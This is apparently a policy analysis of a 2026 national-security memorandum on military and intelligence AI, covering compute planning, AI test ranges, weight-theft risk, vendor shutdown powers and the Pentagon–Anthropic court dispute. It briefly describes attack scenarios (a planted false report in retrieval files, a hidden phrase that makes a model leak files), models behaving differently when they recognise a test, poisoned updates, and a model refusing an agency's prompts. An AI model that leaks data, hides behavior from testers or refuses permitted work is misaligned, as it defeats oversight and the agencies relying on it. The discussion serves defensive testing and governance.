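A good roadmap would state how many chips each agency needs at each classification level, which existing sites have enough electricity for them, what the remaining capacity would cost and who would pay. It would also separate the chips needed to run models from those needed to train them, because an agency that only runs commercial models needs far fewer. Without numbers, nobody could check whether agencies had the "adequate access" promised in the section.

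Under NSPM-12, the Committee on National Security Systems was to report by September 10 on classified cloud services for civilian agencies, and to draft the report together with the roadmap. Few civilian agencies could fill a secure data center on their own, so they have the most to gain from sharing one.

Agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House in September, and the president sends his budget to Congress in early February. A roadmap finished on September 3 was just in time to influence the budget for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Agencies can start sooner by moving existing money or renting capacity. Even if the roadmap stays secret, the president's February budget may show whether anyone acted on it.

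The test range would be a closed copy of real networks on which testers can attack an AI system without endangering a mission. The Pentagon already has such a range for ordinary cyberattacks. On an AI range, testers might insert a false report into the files that an intelligence model searches and see whether the model repeats it as fact. They could then repeat the test on the next version.

The testers should not work for the office that is buying the system, and they need the exact version, settings and tools that soldiers or analysts will use. The test range also has to look like real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The best evidence that the range works would be that officials delayed or cancelled a deployment because of test results.

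### Exchanges, and the risk of more copies

Section 4(f) orders exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are separately secured parts of the government's networks. If one agency has trained a model to translate a rare dialect, another agency could use that model instead of paying to train its own.

Moving an unclassified model onto a Secret network is fairly simple, but moving a model in the other direction is much harder. A model can repeat passages from its training data, so officials would normally have to treat one trained on Top Secret reports as Top Secret. No test can reliably show that a model's weights contain nothing secret. Giving cleared users access to such a model is also a problem, because most are allowed to see only the secrets they need for their jobs. A document system can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but a model's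 weights cannot be separated by permission in the same way.

Agencies can avoid much of this risk by exchanging general models instead of models trained on intelligence, and by keeping the secrets in separate documents. The model then looks up only the documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Some tasks will still need a model trained on intelligence.

Exchanges also increase the number of places from which a thief could take the weights. As an invented example, suppose 12 agencies each keep a complete copy of a model, and each site has a 2 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single site.

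| Arrangement | Sites with a complete copy | Assumed yearly chance of theft per site | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agency has its own copy | 12 | 2% | 22% |
| Two shared sites, equally safe | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Two shared sites, twice as likely to lose a copy | 2 | 4% | 8% |

Spies would probably try harder to get into a shared site, but sharing would be the worse choice only if each of the two shared sites were more than five times as risky as a single agency's site. The number of copies matters less if every site runs the same flawed software, because one attack method might work everywhere.

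Shared hosting makes access to the model less reliable. If both sites fail, all 12 agencies lose the model at once, and a unit that loses its connection in a war loses access immediately. A sensible compromise is to give remote units a smaller model that runs on their own hardware, because a thief who stole it would get much less than the full model.

Access logs can reveal theft early, though they don't prevent it. A server reads the whole weights file when it starts and has little reason to do so again, so a full read without a restart should set off an alarm. If the site also limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day and staff respond within a day, a thief can take at most 0.5 percent of a 2-terabyte model. The logs have to be kept on a machine where the server's administrators cannot edit them. Logs of users' questions need at least as much protection, since a spy who obtained them from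 a shared site would learn what a dozen agencies want to know.

Agencies can also reduce the number of complete copies within a site. A large model already runs across many chips, so each server can hold one part of it, encrypted with its own key. Someone who steals a single server then gets only a fragment. The backup still contains the whole model and needs the strictest protection.

These protections matter most for models that only the government has. If a developer also serves a model's weights from 20 commercial data centers, a thief will probably try those first, so one more copy in a SCIF adds little risk.

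### Baseline practices and the governance policy

The NSA had published several guides on AI security before NSPM-11. Its AI Security Center's April 2024 guidance was meant for defense contractors and owners of national security systems, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The NSA followed it with a May 2025 guide on protecting AI training data and a December 2025 guide on AI in industrial machinery. On April 30, 2026, the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and others in issuing a guide on AI agents.

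The section 5(e) baseline could take much of its material from these guides, but it has to be stricter than advice. Any agency could claim to meet a rule like "Protect model weights appropriately." A good baseline would use rules specific enough for an inspector to tell whether an agency has complied, such as "Store weights only on listed servers, and report any other copy within 72 hours." It would also set a deadline for meeting each rule and name an office outside the agency to check compliance.

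NSPM-12 provides some of the enforcement. It requires agencies to obey the Committee on National Security Systems, keep an inventory of their national security systems, and treat standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so Commerce may influence how agencies protect their AI even though it has no role in NSPM-11. NIST has also drafted a guide called the Cyber AI Profile, which is not automatically a binding standard. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider the guide when writing security rules for AI contractors.

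NSPM-12 also set a timetable for new rules on reporting security incidents. If every office used all the time it was allowed, the agencies' own policies would be due on December 9. The baseline should state which AI failures count as reportable incidents, including the theft of a model and cases where a model reveals a secret to a cleared user who is not entitled to see it. NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" already mentions "data loss or spillage".

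The governance policy in section 3(c) covers how agencies may use AI in national security systems and how they secure it. Under the White House text, the policy should be consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with the civilian rules in a budget office memorandum, M-25-21. Under those rules, agencies must test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they cannot meet the minimum requirements.

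EPIC objects that Trump's memorandum lacks a framework like the one that came with Biden's, which banned certain uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices. The section 3(c) policy could supply one. Readers can judge that policy by whether it lists forbidden uses, limits who can grant exceptions, and requires reports to someone outside the agency.

Agencies already have some interim guidance on using classified information with AI. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, issued it in a notice on March 30, conceding that agencies are often adopting AI faster than officials can write guidance (ISOO, 2026).

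### Standard tests

Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation." Testers run the system and evaluate the results against a standard. Verification means checking that the system meets its specifications, and validation means checking that it helps with the actual job. A translation model might pass verification because it handles ten languages quickly and keeps data inside the network, but it would fail validation if analysts using it missed more important messages than before.

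The methods should specify how many trials a claim requires. If a system makes no serious mistake in 300 trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, because a system with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a serious mistake. These results apply only to situations like those tested. An enemy will look for the unusual question that makes the system fail, so agencies also need people who deliberately attack it.

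Section 5(f) also covers "conformity verification and sustainment" of high-security systems. Conformity verification presumably means checking that the system in use is the one that passed testing. Comparing fingerprints of the weights can show whether the weights have changed, but it won't detect a changed instruction or a new tool, either of which can alter the model's behavior. Sustainment means keeping the system fit for use, which requires a rule on which changes call for a new test.

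The assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz include a warning that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". A practical way to check the verification methods is to have two laboratories test the same system independently and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match, one agency can accept another's results, which would shorten the wait for new models on classified networks.

### What has appeared since June 2026

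As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the computing roadmap, the governance policy or the baseline practices. That does not show that anyone missed a deadline, since the baseline may still be under review and the roadmap may be classified. Public information about the Pentagon's AI work may also be shrinking. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts wanted the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done.

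Several secure computing projects have made progress, but most began before NSPM-11. On June 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud built with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data, the first authorized to handle such data across the agency's sites. Trump had signed NSPM-11 only 25 days earlier, so work on the cloud must have started well before he signed it.

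The same day, Amazon launched a cloud for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). The credits are a supplier's discount, not money from Congress, and leaving Amazon's cloud may be expensive for agencies once the credits run out.

In July, the NNSA (2026) presented plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision, which it expects to deploy fully in 2027 and 2028. The Energy Department first announced both in October 2025, according to Bennet's (2026) *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

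The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for AI in science, has the most visible funding. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reported its $5 billion launch on July 23. Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories, will lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). The $5 billion is a poor measure of spending on NSPM-11's security provisions because these projects use AI for research rather than secure it.

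Genesis does have a classified side. The NNSA asked companies for ideas on developing and running AI with classified data, with answers due in January 2026. Its head, Brandon Williams, described his job as running "the dark side" of the program, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). Williams argued that the government can no longer take five to seven years to buy a computer system and that agencies working separately will fall behind industry. He prefers shared cloud services for reasons of speed, but they would also leave fewer complete copies of the weights to guard.

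Other projects put data centers on federal land. On July 20, the NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation. The lease was not yet final. The Energy Department had identified the site in April 2025. The announcement cites three of Trump's executive orders but not NSPM-11.

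Nine days later, the department announced a partnership in western Kentucky that it expects to create about 8,000 construction jobs (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes an AI data center and gas complex at a former uranium plant. But in August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had stopped accepting the proposals it had requested at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

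The Army made its offer later, in November, when it invited developers to build commercial power plants and data centers at nine bases under a program that began in February. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, quotes the Army's warning that it would not consider "a data center-only" proposal. The power projects must be able to supply electricity for 14 days without the grid, according to *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026), a report by the Russian trade site ServerNews. That condition suggests the Army wants reliable power for its bases at least as much as AI computing.

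A data center on an Army base gets a fence, guards and perhaps a power plant, but inside it could still be an ordinary commercial site with uncleared staff and an internet connection. To hold classified data, it would need isolated networks, cleared technicians and an official's signed authorization. As landlords, the Army and the Energy Department could require developers to make some space suitable for classified work.

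## Preventing vendors from disabling or changing government models

An agency can lose access to a well-guarded model if the supplier can switch it off. In NSPM-11, Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and in section 2(c) he treated both American companies and foreign adversaries as possible threats to availability.

### What section 2(c) requires

Under the White House text, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that people depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

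The word "capability" makes section 2(c) demanding, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if it has promised not to. Agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid the company to use that capability, not remove it. Read strictly, the rule would bar agencies from depending on any model that a vendor hosts. Agencies will probably read it more loosely, because the strict reading would deprive them of many commercial services.

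It is also unclear whether the government can approve a shutdown, because the phrase about approval comes directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. The White House fact sheet applies "prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. That reading is more practical, since an agency may want a vendor's help to stop a system that hackers have taken over.

No agency can fully guarantee the part of section 2(c) about adversaries. Iran's drones disabled data centers in the Gulf, and no contract could have prevented that. For foreign attacks, the section makes sense only as a duty to reduce the risk.

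Section 2(c) also requires AI to be controllable, so someone must still be able to turn the system off. That ability therefore moves from the vendor to the government, and a spy who took over a government administrator's account could use it.

### Ending contracts under section 3(b)

Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. An agency can terminate for default if the contractor failed to perform, and the contractor may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault, but the government then pays for the work done so far. A company that met its contract obligations has not defaulted, so an agency that objects to its other conduct would normally have to terminate for convenience.

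Section 2 sets policies for agencies, so it is hard to know what a company must do to violate them. A vendor that twice cut off a system during operations would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a vendor that refuses to allow certain uses would. The introduction to the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz describes section 3(b) as aimed at companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology", but section 2 does not explicitly require vendors to permit every lawful use. Officials could argue that a contractual limit "prevents use" of a system. A company could reply that declining to sell something is different from disabling what it has sold.

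Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the report, so granting one has some political downside. It is unclear from the text whether they can renew a waiver. A year is a realistic limit, since the Pentagon's move off Anthropic's models was still unfinished after six months.

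### Ways to keep a model available

| Method | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy on government hardware | Remote shutdown or changes by the vendor | The government has to repair and guard the copy |
| Frozen version | Unannounced changes | Known flaws remain |
| Notice before updates | Surprises | The agency may be slow to test the update |
| Escrow | A vendor that goes bankrupt or walks away | The copy may not work when needed |
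| Several suppliers | One company's refusal or failure | Switching takes time |

Running a copy of the model on hardware that the government controls gives the strongest protection, and the Pentagon already had something close to this with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, nobody disputed that Anthropic only supplied the model and could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy. Anthropic also could not see the military's prompts. A deployed model did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use.

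Hosting does not help if the model itself refuses a task. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An agency can find such refusals before an update by giving the old and new versions the same thousand typical tasks and comparing the results. Advance notice is valuable mainly because it allows this testing, so it needs to give the agency enough time to run the tests.

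Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company stores an encrypted copy of the model and releases it to the government if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. Escrow is most useful for a model that normally runs on the vendor's servers. The package must include the software that runs the model, and the agency needs spare chips and a chance to rehearse running it. The hardest term to negotiate is which events trigger release. If the government could get the copy whenever a vendor refused a lawful use, escrow would let it bypass the vendor's limits.

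Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 gave military and intelligence leaders until October 3 to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from multiple vendors. A second model can serve as a backup only if it already has security approval. Staff also need to have tested it on the same job, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

Putting weights on government hardware also makes the agency responsible for much of their security. If a spy steals the agency's copy, the developer loses its most valuable secret and may never find out, because the logs are classified. NSPM-11 does not require the agency to tell the developer or pay for the loss. A developer could reasonably ask for a list of sites that hold its weights, prompt notice of any theft, and a say in the security rules. Without these terms, the developer may prefer to supply an older model, which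 would defeat Trump's aim of getting the newest models to the agencies.

### When the vendor finds a serious flaw

Suppose a developer discovers that a short phrase hidden in a document makes its model copy other files into answers. An intelligence agency runs the same model on a classified network, where it reads documents taken from foreign governments. The developer wants to fix or withdraw every copy of the model immediately.

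When a vendor finds a flaw in its model, it can add a filter on its own servers within hours, but it cannot change the agency's copy, as section 2(c) intends. If the agency needs three months to approve a new version, its copy keeps the flaw for that long. Attackers may learn of the flaw from the fix to the commercial service, and the government's copy would then be one of the last they could exploit.

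If the developer hosts the model for the agency, the developer could withdraw it at once. That would protect the files, but a unit in the middle of an operation would lose the model without warning, and the developer would have done what section 2(c) is meant to prevent.

It would probably be best to require the vendor to warn the agency within hours but not allow it to act alone. An official on call at all times would then decide what to do. The NSA director's emergency powers over national security systems could provide the authority. The official could start with small steps, such as blocking the phrase or removing the model's access to other files, while engineers test the new version. Agencies should also decide in advance what happens to each system if nobody can reach the official. A flawed model that helps detect incoming drones should probably keep running, but one that summarises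 reports can stop for a day.

Even an urgent fix needs some testing, because a rushed update is a good opportunity to slip in a harmful change. Testers could spend a few hours checking the new version on the most important tasks, put it into use, and keep the old one ready in case the full tests later find a problem.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and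 Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

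Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, the Pentagon had a serious practical objection, because commanders would not want to wait for a vendor's answer during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

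On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

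Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a law on military purchasing, and the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

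At the hearing on May 19, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder step because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could have just stopped buying from the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not then enter new defense contracts but could continue its contracts with other agencies. Trump signed NSPM-11 less than three weeks after the hearing, before either court had issued its final ruling.

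Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and broken the purchasing law. That law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not apply to an open disagreement over contract terms. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Its remaining concern was that the company might "poison" an update, but Lin noted that many other vendors could do the same.

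The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

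The majority's fear has a technical basis, because tests cannot prove that a new model is free of hidden behavior, but this is true of every developer's models. Anthropic differed by insisting on limits that it stated openly, and the judges disagreed about how much that revealed about the risk of secret manipulation. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so the dispute was about the additional penalties rather than whether it could replace Claude.

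On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

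The California decision is partly reassuring to the government about section 3(b), because ending a contract for convenience is the sort of ordinary step that Lin thought the Pentagon should have considered. But if an agency counted a company's public criticism as part of a "pattern of conduct", it would invite the same First Amendment claim.

### A partner to protect and a designated risk

Anthropic is one of the developers whose technology section 4(c) is meant to protect, so the government has to cooperate with a company that the Pentagon calls a risk. In April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on Mythos. The NSA also used the model. By December, the NSA was publicly describing joint work with AI companies against foreign spies while, according to press reports, asking some of them to pause cryptography research.

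The designation was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that under the designation contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a poisoned model could put flaws into the software it writes.

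NSPM-11 partly allows for the conflict, because its examples of acceptable waivers include threat intelligence sharing and testing. An agency could therefore exclude a company's products and still exchange warnings with it. But a company normally keeps a facility clearance only while it has classified work. If it lost that work, its staff might no longer be able to read the most useful warnings.

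Trust is a bigger problem. Anthropic may worry that the Pentagon, its opponent in court, will use the results of a red-team exercise as evidence against it. The company would have less to fear if an agency outside the Pentagon kept the results, but that would exclude the NSA.

The dispute may also make other developers hesitate to report a flaw or warn that a model is unsuitable for a task, if they think that asking awkward questions could lose them contracts. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Agencies could make vendors less hesitant by stating in their contracts that good-faith warnings never count as inconsistent conduct.

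### Who sets the limits on use

In his assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen distinguishes between who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. He argues that section 2(c) settles the question of control in the government's favor by ruling out "kill switches". The section leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides the limits on the system's use. Anthropic could give up every technical means of interfering with Claude and still refuse to sell it for the two prohibited uses.

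Defenders of the government's position think vendors should have no such say. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is a good argument for section 2(c) and for buying from another vendor, but a weaker one for the designation, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

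If vendors set no limits, the only limits left are the law and the government's interpretation of it. Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is still lawful. For example, an agency might legally buy records of people's movements and use AI to build a profile of each person, which would once have taken thousands of analysts.

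EPIC also objects that section 2(d) refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. A memorandum cannot remove those protections, and the same sentence requires agencies to follow the Constitution. The wording could still mislead an official who relies on it to decide whose data to protect.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who assessed the memorandum alongside Nguyen, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He also wants Congress to watch national security uses of AI closely as it writes the annual defense act.

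Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings in a June letter. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, she said that the voluntary model reviews in Trump's executive order gave companies a "free pass", and she criticised the controls on chip exports. Her letter was not about section 2(c).

The government does not appear to have published a standard contract clause for section 2(c) since June. The White House fact sheet mentions the May agreements with eight companies but gives none of the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies have given up the power to disable their models, or whether they accepted "any lawful use" without conditions.

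Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the assurance rules and the revised policy on autonomous weapons into defense and intelligence legislation. The 2027 defense act was still a bill in early December. A statute could set the same limits for every vendor, so the limits would no longer depend on what one company was willing to sell. It could also give people a right to enforce those limits in court. NSPM-11 expressly creates no such right in section 7(c).
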